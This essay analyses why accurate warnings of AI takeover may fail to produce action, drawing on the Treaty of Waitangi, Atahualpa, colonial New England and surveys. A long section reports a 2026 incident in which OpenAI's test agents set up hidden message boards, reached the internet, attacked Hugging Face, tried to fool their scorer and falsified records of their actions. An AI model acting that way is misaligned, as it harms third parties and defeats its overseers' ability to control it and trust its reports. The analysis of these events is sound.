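# Why an accurate early warning of AI takeover may not be enough

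## What has to happen after a warning for it to help

An early warning is a statement that a danger is coming, made while people can still do something about it. Governments and researchers work hard to make these warnings more accurate, whether the danger is a war, a hurricane or, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. But an accurate warning does not always help. Some societies knew that a stronger power was about to displace them, and people in them said so publicly, but they still lost their land or independence.

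One of the people who said so was Rewa, a chief of the Ngāpuhi people in the north of New Zealand. On 5 February 1840 Captain William Hobson of the Royal Navy met the northern chiefs at Waitangi and asked them to sign a treaty which, in its English text, ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria. Hobson's dispatch to the governor in Sydney, *His Excellency the Lieutenant-Governor to His Excellency Sir George Gipps*, reproduced in the online archive NZETC, reports that Rewa told the other chiefs to send Hobson away. "Your land will be taken from you," it quotes him as saying, and he warned that they would lose their dignity as chiefs too. Hobson had a stake in how Rewa's speech was reported, and he suspected that somebody had put Rewa up to it. But Rewa hardly needed prompting, since in the modern English version printed by The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, he pointed to Sydney and the other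 lands the English had already taken over.

The next day about 43 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi (Hobson counted 46), and Rewa's name is on the sheet, as NZHistory's *Sheet 1 — The Waitangi Sheet* records. Māori still controlled most of the North Island in the early 1860s. After confiscations and the Māori Land Court took effect, only the East Coast and the centre of the island had substantial Māori holdings by 1910, as the maps in Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* show. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* puts the Māori share of land nationwide at around 8% in 1920.

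Rewa was right about the land, and Tāmati Wāka Nene, whose speech helped turn the meeting in Hobson's favour, had the same fear. He asked Hobson never to let anyone wrest the land from them. But he differed from Rewa over the remedy. By NZHistory's account, he argued that it was too late to stop the Europeans arriving, and that the treaty was therefore a suitable agreement. If he was right, the chiefs could have believed every word Rewa said, refused to sign, and lost the land anyway. What else has to be true for an accurate warning to help?

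### The warning about AI

AI takeover means AI systems gaining decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, so that people can no longer reverse it. It doesn't have to involve robots or a sudden revolt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on. This kind of loss would be bad, but it isn't a takeover as defined here.

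The worry is that a system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend has a reason to resist correction, and that a capable enough system might succeed. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, described some early signs of this in IST's *Q&A* (2026) on "warning shots", which are alarming AI incidents short of catastrophe that might move people to act. In research settings, models have deceived their evaluators and modified code to avoid shutdown. Some such behaviour has also appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. Her co-author Ritika Verma said that the line between the third and fourth of their five levels of severity is the point where people may lose the ability to reverse course. None of this proves that a takeover is coming. Some informed people think the danger is remote, others think there is ample time to deal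 with it, and either group may be right. But even a doubter can ask what would follow if the warning were accurate.

### Four ways for a response to fail

A warning helps only if several conditions are met. Somebody has to see the danger. The people with the power to act have to believe it is real and agree to act. They need an available action that works, and they have to finish it in time. An accurate early warning meets only the first condition, and any of the others can fail.

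| Failure | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|
| Perception failure | The people who would need to act do not believe or understand the warning |
| Coordination failure | Enough parties believe the warning and could succeed together, but they do not act together |
| Capacity failure | Even united, the threatened parties have no available action that would work |
| Timing failure | The parties complete too late a response that would have worked earlier |

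An action "works" if it would prevent or contain the danger. A government can react to a warning by holding a summit, passing a resolution and setting up an office, and still do neither.

By definition, a coordination failure occurs only when the parties could have succeeded together. If several peoples quarrelled while an invader approached, but the invader would have beaten all of them combined, they failed because they lacked the capacity to win, however badly they treated each other.

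### Finding the failure that mattered

Real disasters usually involve several of these failures at once, and people writing afterwards tend to pick the most vivid one. A better test is to ask whether fixing one failure, while leaving the others in place, would have changed the outcome. The binding failure is the only one that passes this test.

Suppose two towns, Upham and Netherby, lie below a mountain lake held back only by a bank of loose rock. In January an engineer correctly warns that the September rains will bring the bank down. A drainage channel would empty the lake, but digging it would take the labourers of both towns four months, and neither town has enough of them to do it alone.

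Suppose Netherby's council thinks she has misread her instruments and sends nobody. In September the bank gives way and both towns flood. If the council had believed her and nothing else had changed, the crews would have started in February and emptied the lake by June, so the binding failure was perception. Suppose instead that both councils believe her but never agree on whose pasture the channel should cross. Another report on the lake would not help, because they already believe the first one, but an agreement would have saved both towns, so the binding failure is coordination. In a third case, the councils agree within the week and then discover that the only route runs through granite, which their picks cannot cut. Explosives would work, but neither town has any or can get any before the rains. This is a capacity failure, in which a response exists but the people under threat do not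 have it, and it can happen even when the warning is early and accurate.

"Hold the rest fixed" means holding fixed only what belief could not have changed, such as the number of labourers, the hardness of the rock and the date of the rains. If Netherby had believed the engineer in January, the digging would have started months earlier, so the test has to include that earlier start and its effects.

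The awkward version has two failures: Netherby does not believe the engineer, and the route is granite. If Netherby is persuaded but there are no explosives, twice as many people dig, but they still can't get through the rock before the flood in September. If explosives arrive but Netherby remains unpersuaded, Upham lacks the hands to clear the channel. Either failure is enough to flood both towns, so fixing only one achieves nothing, and the case has no binding failure. Somebody who saw the towns flood after Netherby was persuaded might well conclude that the persuasion was a waste of effort, even though it was half of what the towns needed.

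Fixing the binding failure is also not always the easiest way to help. In the version where only Netherby's disbelief stood in the way, a mechanical digger in Upham would have saved both towns without changing anyone's mind in Netherby. The towns had no capacity failure, since together they could already dig the channel, but extra capacity in Upham would have made Netherby's belief unnecessary.

At Waitangi, it is harder to tell whether heeding the warning would have helped. If every chief had agreed with Rewa and nobody had signed, Māori might have kept the land. The treaty made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Māori land, and the Crown used that right to buy two-thirds of the country, according to Tupu.nz. Without signatures, it would at least have needed another way to get the land. But Nene's argument is a reason to doubt that refusing would have been enough, and so is the treaty's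 preamble, which describes emigration from Europe and Australia as already rapid and still going on. Hobson's dispatch cannot settle the question, because nobody can test what would have happened without the signatures. If nothing anyone did after February 1840 could have worked, Rewa's warning was accurate but came too late to help.

### Earlier schemes

George and Holl (1997) studied the gap between warning and action among diplomats trying to head off crises before they grow, in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. They took it as common ground that prevention has no chance without early warning. The harder part comes after the warning. Much of the research on forecasting wars and similar crises has assumed that a more accurate forecast will bring a prompter response. Forecasts did improve,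 impressively in some cases, but the people who build warning systems kept complaining that decision makers made too little use of them.

The other half of George and Holl's title, "missed opportunities", assumes that there was an opportunity. That is often a reasonable assumption for a strong state deciding whether to intervene in somebody else's crisis, but whether Ngāpuhi had an opportunity in 1840 is in dispute.

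*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman of Harvard and Michael Watkins, who study organisations, is about disasters in which "leaders unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" but took no effective preventive action. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) applied this definition to New Orleans. In 2001 FEMA, the US disaster agency, had ranked damage to the city among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. That year, less than four years before Katrina, a Houston newspaper also reported scientists' estimate that an approaching storm would strand 250,000 people or more.

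Bazerman and Watkins give leaders three tasks: recognition (seeing the threat), prioritization (ranking it high enough) and mobilization (gathering the resources to meet it). Bazerman explained in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) that failing at any one of these is enough to fail altogether. He used the scheme to analyse the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that the Clinton administration had recognised the danger, since a commission under Vice President Gore had identified weaknesses in airport security, but ranked it too low, and that the George W. Bush administration failed to recognise it. He also claimed that the attacks would not have occurred if the airlines had sealed every cockpit door beforehand, at a cost of about $1 billion. This claim has the form of the test for a binding failure. If he is right, the United States had an effective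 response available, the capacity to carry it out, and years in which to do so.

Their other main cases are similar, which helps explain why the word "mobilization" has to cover so much. Bazerman and Watkins wrote for leaders who already command an organisation or a government. Such leaders "mobilize available resources", in Bazerman's phrase, and the reader can assume that those resources would be enough. When the threatened parties are weak, lack a common leader, or start late, mobilization involves three separate questions: whether the parties act together, whether anything they could do would work, and whether they finish within the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the moment when no response can work any longer. The four failures add to the earlier schemes mainly by separating these questions. A people with no effective weapon needs very different help from a people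 with a divided council, although both have failed to mobilize.

Bazerman also gives a reason to be wary of looking for a binding failure. He writes that people explaining an event tend to settle on one cause, and that a policy aimed at that cause lets the others get worse. His example is the argument over whether promiscuity or a lack of birth control causes teenage pregnancy, when the obvious answer is both. The worry is fair, but using the test does not require assuming a single cause. In the case of the granite and the disbelieving council, applying it reveals no single binding failure and shows that the towns needed two remedies.

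### Where the borders blur

A drawback of the finer division is that it no longer treats prioritization as a separate step. A government may believe a warning but rank it below next year's growth. Bazerman thought the Bush administration did this with climate change, and that its professed doubts were political cover for that choice. If so, its inaction only looked like a failure of perception, and better evidence would have changed little.

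The type of failure depends on why the party ranks the danger low. If it underrates how large or how near the danger is, it has not understood the warning, and this is a failure of perception. If it understands well enough but expects to bear the burden of restraint while its rivals carry on, this is a failure of coordination, provided that they could succeed together. None of the four definitions fits well when a party understands the danger and could prevent it alone but would still rather not bear the burden, perhaps because most of the loss will fall on people not yet born.

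It also matters which part of a government believes a warning, because the branch that believes it may not be the one whose vote decides the matter. Bazerman notes that Clinton and Gore may well have recognised the threat of climate change and given it priority, but Congress had done neither, and US support for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse emissions, was doomed.

Coordination failures can also overlap with timing failures. Suppose Upham and Netherby argue about the pasture until June, then agree and dig the channel competently, but are still a few weeks from finishing when the rains come. They did act together, and the same channel would have saved them if they had started it in April or if the flood had come later, so this is a timing failure caused by slow agreement.

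## Perception: why accurate warnings are not believed

Rewa could point to Sydney when he warned the chiefs at Waitangi, but Atahualpa, who ruled the Inca Empire in 1532, had no such example. He had just beaten his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war, and that November he was camped outside Cajamarca, in the mountains of what is now Peru, with an army of perhaps 40,000 to 80,000 men. Francisco Pizarro was climbing towards him from the coast with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. An Inca envoy visited the Spaniards on their way up and, according to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), reported that they were not fighting men and that he could tie them all up with the help of 200 men.

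Atahualpa let them come. On 16 November he went to meet Pizarro in the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards were hiding in the surrounding buildings. They charged out with horses, steel swords and a few guns, killed thousands of people before dark, and took Atahualpa prisoner. They executed him the following year.

This was a true perception failure. Atahualpa had sole command of an army, and Pizarro's men had spent days on mountain paths where a small force could have stopped them. If he had understood what the Spaniards could do, and nothing else had changed, he could have attacked them on the road or stayed in his camp. Better judgement that week would very probably have saved him from capture at Cajamarca, though it might not have saved the empire, because Spain would have sent other expeditions.

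Diamond's explanation is that Atahualpa had never heard of anything similar happening, whereas Pizarro knew how Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in Mexico. Few people who disregard a warning today are so badly informed. The executives and ministers who hear warnings about AI have often read the arguments, and some can recite them well. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation if they still don't believe the arguments.

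### When doubt is reasonable

Most alarms are false, and people who hear a lot of them learn to discount them. Suppose the district with the mountain lakes has 1,000 of them, of which 100 (10%) will burst their banks. The engineers are competent but nervous. They flag 90 of the 100 dangerous lakes, but also 270 of the 900 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 30%. Only 90 of their 360 warnings are true, so a Netherby councillor who hears that the lake above the town will burst should raise the estimate from 10% to only 25%. The councillor would be right to think the warning is probably false, even if this lake turns out to be one of the 90.

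Netherby's disbelief would still be a perception failure, but nobody reasoned badly. Scolding the council for complacency would not help, but reducing false alarms would. If the engineers flagged every dangerous lake instead of nine in ten, the chance that a warning is correct would rise from 25% to 27%. If they instead cut their false-alarm rate from 30% to 10%, it would rise from 25% to 50%.

A second opinion also helps if it is independent. If another engineer with the same record surveys the 360 flagged lakes without seeing the first engineer's notes, she will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and 81 of the 270 safe ones, so a lake flagged by both has a 50% chance of bursting. If she only reads the first engineer's notes and agrees, the chance stays at 25%. Similarly, how much an open letter about AI with a thousand signatures should move a reader depends on how many of the signers worked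 the matter out for themselves.

Even if everyone on the council accepts the engineer's 25% estimate, they may disagree about digging the channel, because acting is worthwhile only if the chance of the danger exceeds the cost of the response divided by the loss it would avert. Suppose the flood would do £1 million of damage. One councillor thinks the channel would cost £100,000, which makes the threshold 10%, and votes to dig. Another puts the cost at £400,000, because taking every labourer off the farms for four months would also ruin the harvest. That makes the threshold 40%, so this councillor votes against.

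People can agree on how likely a danger is and still disagree about what to do, as physicists did in 1939. Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium, in case it led to a German bomb. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it.

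The loss from an AI takeover would be so large that even a small chance of it seems to justify a great deal of effort. Sceptics fairly reply that the same reasoning would oblige people to act on any story that was frightening enough. Slowing AI down would also do harm, for example by delaying new medicines, and it might not prevent a takeover. If a response has only a one in ten chance of working, the probability of takeover must be ten times higher to justify it than if the response were certain to work. So a person can take the warning seriously, weigh the odds honestly, and decide not to act. They can also wait for better evidence, but this is sensible only if they will still be able to act when it arrives.

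### A room full of smoke

People rarely decide on their own how seriously to take a warning. They look at how worried others seem, which is often sensible, since others may know something they don't. This goes wrong when everyone does it at once. Each person is privately uneasy but appears calm while checking the others, sees that they appear calm too, and concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

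Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. While the students wrote, the experimenters pumped smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would report it. They waited six minutes, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

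| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke |
| One student with two actors who ignored it | 1 of 10 students reported it |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

Somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups of three. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone (75%), all three would have stayed silent only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

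The students who stayed put told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The samples were small, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of seeing other people stay calm from the fear of looking foolish in front of them. But the students' explanations suggest that being with others changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do.

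Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover, built on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are drills or burnt toast. He argued that no event would make it acceptable to act on AGI in this way before it was too late, and that people waiting for one would keep waiting. Even inventors can misjudge how soon their own technology will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

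Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms do what Yudkowsky described, because people so often ignore them. Groups also leave when the smoke thickens, when someone with authority tells them to go, or when one person leaves and the others follow. She argued that the lack of a single alarm matters less than it seems, because many smaller signals can gradually make concern respectable, and people can work on producing those signals.

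Events since then fit Grace's view better, at least on whether people can talk about the danger. Chief executives of AI companies now discuss it in public, and no single event made that possible. But Yudkowsky's worry was about acting in time, and mounting evidence of danger helps only if people act on it while they still can.

### Whether an incident would settle it

Many people who work on AI policy have hoped for a warning shot, a dramatic incident that might persuade the people whom arguments have not. One 2026 framework, written by advocates of an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, lists what such an incident would need. It would have to happen at all, and early enough to leave time for a response. It would have to be visceral, sudden and surprising. People would have to blame AI for it and react by wanting less AI development rather than more. Someone would also need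 a workable policy ready.

A pandemic that killed millions could fail as a warning about AI, even if a terrorist had caused it with an AI's help. People often use this example, and such a pandemic would be visceral and sudden. But people still argue about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder still to show that an AI had helped to design a virus. Even if investigators showed this, governments might well respond by buying more AI to detect and treat the next outbreak. They would also be busy with the pandemic, while AI developers might carry on much as before.

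*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt, makes a similar point about COVID in the *Will there be warning shots?* section of its online supplement. It notes that some experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic might have started with a leak, yet this research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

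The pseudonymous writer Gwern raises a more basic objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* A warning shot is a conclusion that somebody draws from an event, and other people can draw a different conclusion from the same event. Because a warning shot stops short of disaster, people can always call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. People found the threats funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and Sydney became a joke on the internet. Similarly, some people see near misses in the Cold War as evidence of how close the world came to nuclear war, while others see them as evidence that the safeguards worked. Gwern's argument establishes that no incident can force people to agree, but not that incidents never change anyone's mind.

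Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is callous and lazy to hope for a warning shot. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients after calculating that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and the next story will shock them less. Elmore believes an incident can only move people who have already thought about what it would mean. Her own warning shot was the first time she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. She left her job in another field and started PauseAI US months later, but only because she had already spent years thinking about what a talking machine would imply. She concludes that campaigners should be persuading people now, with the evidence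 they already have.

Others accept most of this but still think it is useful to prepare for incidents, especially ambiguous ones. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a model with unwanted aims might try something early and clumsily before it is retrained. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might overestimate its abilities and get caught. Early arguments about AI takeover often assumed instead that a dangerous system would hide its aims until it could win. If an incident could lead to either a good response or a bad one, preparation could make the good one more likely. For instance, a company or government could write down how it would respond to a particular incident before it had a product launch to protect. The danger is that people watching for warning shots will start to exaggerate weak ones, which raises the false-alarm rate and makes the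 next warning less credible.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real example of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. It set tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, to work on a collection of hacking puzzles called ExploitGym. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the puzzles may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898.

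Agents stuck on these puzzles found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal system. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and two days later OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible.

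OpenAI let in investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly found a general way to produce the answers to their puzzles. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, though OpenAI had never switched that check on. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack was mainly a search for information about it. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records it examined.

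The investigators had six days on site and looked mostly at a single week in July. They used AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read the enormous logs. They also gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information, but said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) compares the investigators' account with OpenAI's and finds that they differ on motive. OpenAI's official interpretation is that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers. The paper also gives a lower count of the agents that joined the attack, 533. Around 50 others declined to take part, which makes it hard to argue that the agents could not have known the attack was outside their task.

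Part of the story is a perception failure inside OpenAI. The company says an internal team noticed in late May, six weeks before the attack, that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared system, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and later rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the message board. But the leaders in charge of that response didn't know about the board or grasp what it meant, so the tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another one.

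### One incident, many readings

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world, but not all of its critics agreed. The computer scientist Newport argued in July, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, that the incident was unsurprising because OpenAI had connected an unpredictable model to hacking tools and told it to hack. He blamed OpenAI's sloppiness as it hurried to catch up with its rival Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, went further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She said that talk of rogue machines suited the company because it made the models look powerful and drew attention away from basic engineering that could have prevented the incident.

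Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, read it very differently. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she listed five things she had got wrong before she saw the evidence, including the number of agents, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She predicted that within about six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company. Since future agents might hide their actions better, she was not sure that people would get another warning this clear.

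The lake arithmetic helps explain how informed people could disagree so much. An event is evidence of a danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. In Newport's view, a careless company testing a hacking tool would sooner or later have this kind of accident whether or not AI takeover is a serious possibility, so the accident is almost no evidence of takeover risk. Cotra's view is that large-scale cooperation and falsified records are to be expected on the way to a takeover and would be strange otherwise.

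METR's findings, published after Newport wrote, weaken his case. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into specific test software, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task before they went ahead. Newport's and Khlaaf's points about sloppiness still hold, but they aren't very reassuring. If models act outside their task when a company is careless, safety depends on every company with such models being careful, and OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon.

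The economist Tyler Cowen found it encouraging that the agents did so little harm. Scott Alexander disagreed. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compared this view to that of a patient with early cancer who decides that cancer can't be so bad because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison holds if the danger grows with the ability of the models, since a mild first case is then little guide to later ones. But doctors know from thousands of patients how cancer develops, and nobody has records like that for AI.

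The incident fit some of the framework's conditions well and others badly. AI was clearly responsible, since OpenAI had admitted it. The incident surprised Cotra, although Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's own staff were unsurprised. It hurt nobody, so it was hardly visceral for the public, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He also said the company had paused training. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal" but that people would come to see the incident as a turning point for AI safety.

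Reactions to the incident were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented it as a reason for hospitals, banks and utilities to improve their defences, and noted that Altman was in Washington that week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in after the leading American ones refused to help, and its chief executive promoted the episode as proof of the value of models that anyone can download. Most people drew the lesson they were already inclined to draw, much as Gwern predicted. But OpenAI did make some changes in response, restricting its agents' internet access, tightening its isolation of test systems and putting more computing power into monitoring.

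### The warnings inside OpenAI

In September it emerged that the company had received a more direct warning. A New York Times story, carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that the company added no new security measures. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised security concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

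The executives may have accepted that the monitoring was poor and still badly underestimated what would follow from it, which would make this a perception failure. Their reported reply was about the schedule, and they didn't dispute the facts about monitoring. This suggests low priority more than disbelief, but people often rank a danger low because they don't quite believe in it. An executive who had really expected the models to break into another company within months would hardly have thought the release date more important, if only because of the embarrassment.

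Competition is another possible explanation. If the executives saw the danger clearly but feared that Anthropic would get ahead while they fixed the problem, the failure looks more like one of coordination. But OpenAI could have watched its own tests more closely without anyone else's agreement, and doing so would probably have been far less of a burden than halting development, so this isn't a clean example of a coordination failure. The emails that have come out aren't enough to show which explanation is right. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously, needed to improve faster, and had slowed some of its AI development.

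The story broke the day OpenAI and five other companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page accord called for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but left the companies to police themselves. A company that polices itself has to believe its employees' warnings and act on them, and the two employees said OpenAI had failed to do this.

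### What the public and researchers believe

Most Americans already believe AI could be dangerous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

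According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people come to see the warning as one party's position, those in the other party may stop weighing the evidence and look at who is worried instead, like the students in the waiting room.

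People who tell pollsters they are "concerned" can also be anything from mildly uneasy to terrified, and even those who say AI threatens human survival can vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. An early response depends most on the beliefs of a few hundred people in companies and governments, whom national polls do not single out.

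AI researchers' views are harder to determine. In the best-known survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, before any of this happened, 58% of 2,778 researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* helped to spread that result. But when another survey asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words, extinction did not make the top ten. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named it as their main worry. People who work on existential risk give far higher numbers, as one might expect from their choice of career. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100.

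None of these surveys is very reliable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives response rates of 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for a larger one by O'Donovan and colleagues, so those who answered may not be typical of those invited. Some researchers also object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted taking part in one of the surveys, complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

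Still, the 58% and the 3% are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and spend far more time worrying about misinformation or lost jobs, which seem almost certain. But even a 5% chance would justify any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avert.

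## Coordination: peoples who saw the danger and did not combine

People can believe a warning and still fail to act on it together. In the winter of 1636–37 the Pequots, who lived on the coast of what is now Connecticut, were at war with English colonists and tried to make peace with their old rivals, the Narragansetts. According to *Of Plimouth Plantation*, William Bradford's history of the nearby colony he governed, the Pequots argued that the English were strangers who had begun to spread across the country, and that if the Narragansetts helped destroy the Pequots, the English would soon find a reason to subdue the Narragansetts too. The Pequots proposed to avoid open battle and instead burn the colonists' houses, kill their cattle and ambush them when they went out, until the colonists starved or left.

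Bradford writes that the Narragansetts were half inclined to agree. But the Pequots had wronged them, and English help gave them a chance for revenge, so they joined the English. In 1637 they helped surround a Pequot fort before dawn, and the English set it on fire. Bradford put the dead at about 400. Most of the Narragansetts deserted the campaign soon afterwards.

### Miantonomi's alliance

Five years later the Narragansett leader Miantonomi was making the Pequots' argument. He went to the eastern end of Long Island to win over the Montauketts, and Lion Gardener, an English military engineer who lived on a nearby island, later wrote down what he supposedly told them. In Gardener's account, *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*, Miantonomi said that the English called one another brother and acted as one people, and that Indians had to do the same. He said the English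 had taken the land and cut down the grass and trees, and their hogs were ruining the clam banks. All the sachems (chiefs) from east to west, he said, had agreed to attack on the same day. The Montauketts were to watch for three fires on a clear night forty days later. The next day they were to kill the English men, women and children but spare the cows, which would feed everyone until the deer came back.

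Miantonomi had come and spoken to the old Montaukett counsellors while their sachem, Wyandanch, was away, and they liked the plan. When Wyandanch came home, they told him nothing about it for three days. He went to his friend Gardener, who suggested a way to get the truth out of them. Gardener then sent the details to the leaders of Connecticut and New Haven, but his boat was away and the letters took fifteen days to arrive. The counsellors realised what had happened and secretly sent a canoe to tell the Narragansetts that the English knew everything.

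Wyandanch understood English power as well as Miantonomi did. On an earlier visit, Narragansett envoys had urged him to stop paying the English in wampum (shell beads), and he answered that the English would "come and kill us all, as they did the Pequits". Miantonomi saw the destruction of the Pequots as a reason for everyone to fight together, but Wyandanch saw it as a reason not to fight. Even an accurate warning about a strong enemy can discourage people from resisting, because the enemy's strength makes resistance dangerous.

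Gardener is an imperfect witness because he heard about the speech second-hand and wrote in 1660, when he was trying to persuade the colonial governors that the Narragansetts were still plotting. *Winthrop's Journal*, kept at the time by John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, confirms that the colonists were alarmed but leaves it in doubt whether there was a plot. On 1 September 1642 Winthrop received letters from Connecticut reporting that three Indians had separately revealed a plan to kill all the English after the harvest. Small parties would visit the leading colonists as if to trade, kill them in their houses and take their weapons. Connecticut wanted to attack first and asked Massachusetts for 100 men.

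Massachusetts refused. Its leaders thought the report probable, but they had heard similar stories almost every year, and they suspected that this one came from the quarrel between Miantonomi and Uncas, the sachem of the Mohegans. They summoned Miantonomi to Boston, where he asked to face his accusers and offered to prove that Uncas was the treacherous one. After most of two days, they let him go. Their suspicion of Uncas was reasonable. *Survival, Adaptation, and Bargains* (Aleksandrov, 2023) describes accusations of this kind as Uncas's main political weapon, which he had already used against the Pequots. So it is hard to know how many nations had agreed to join Miantonomi.

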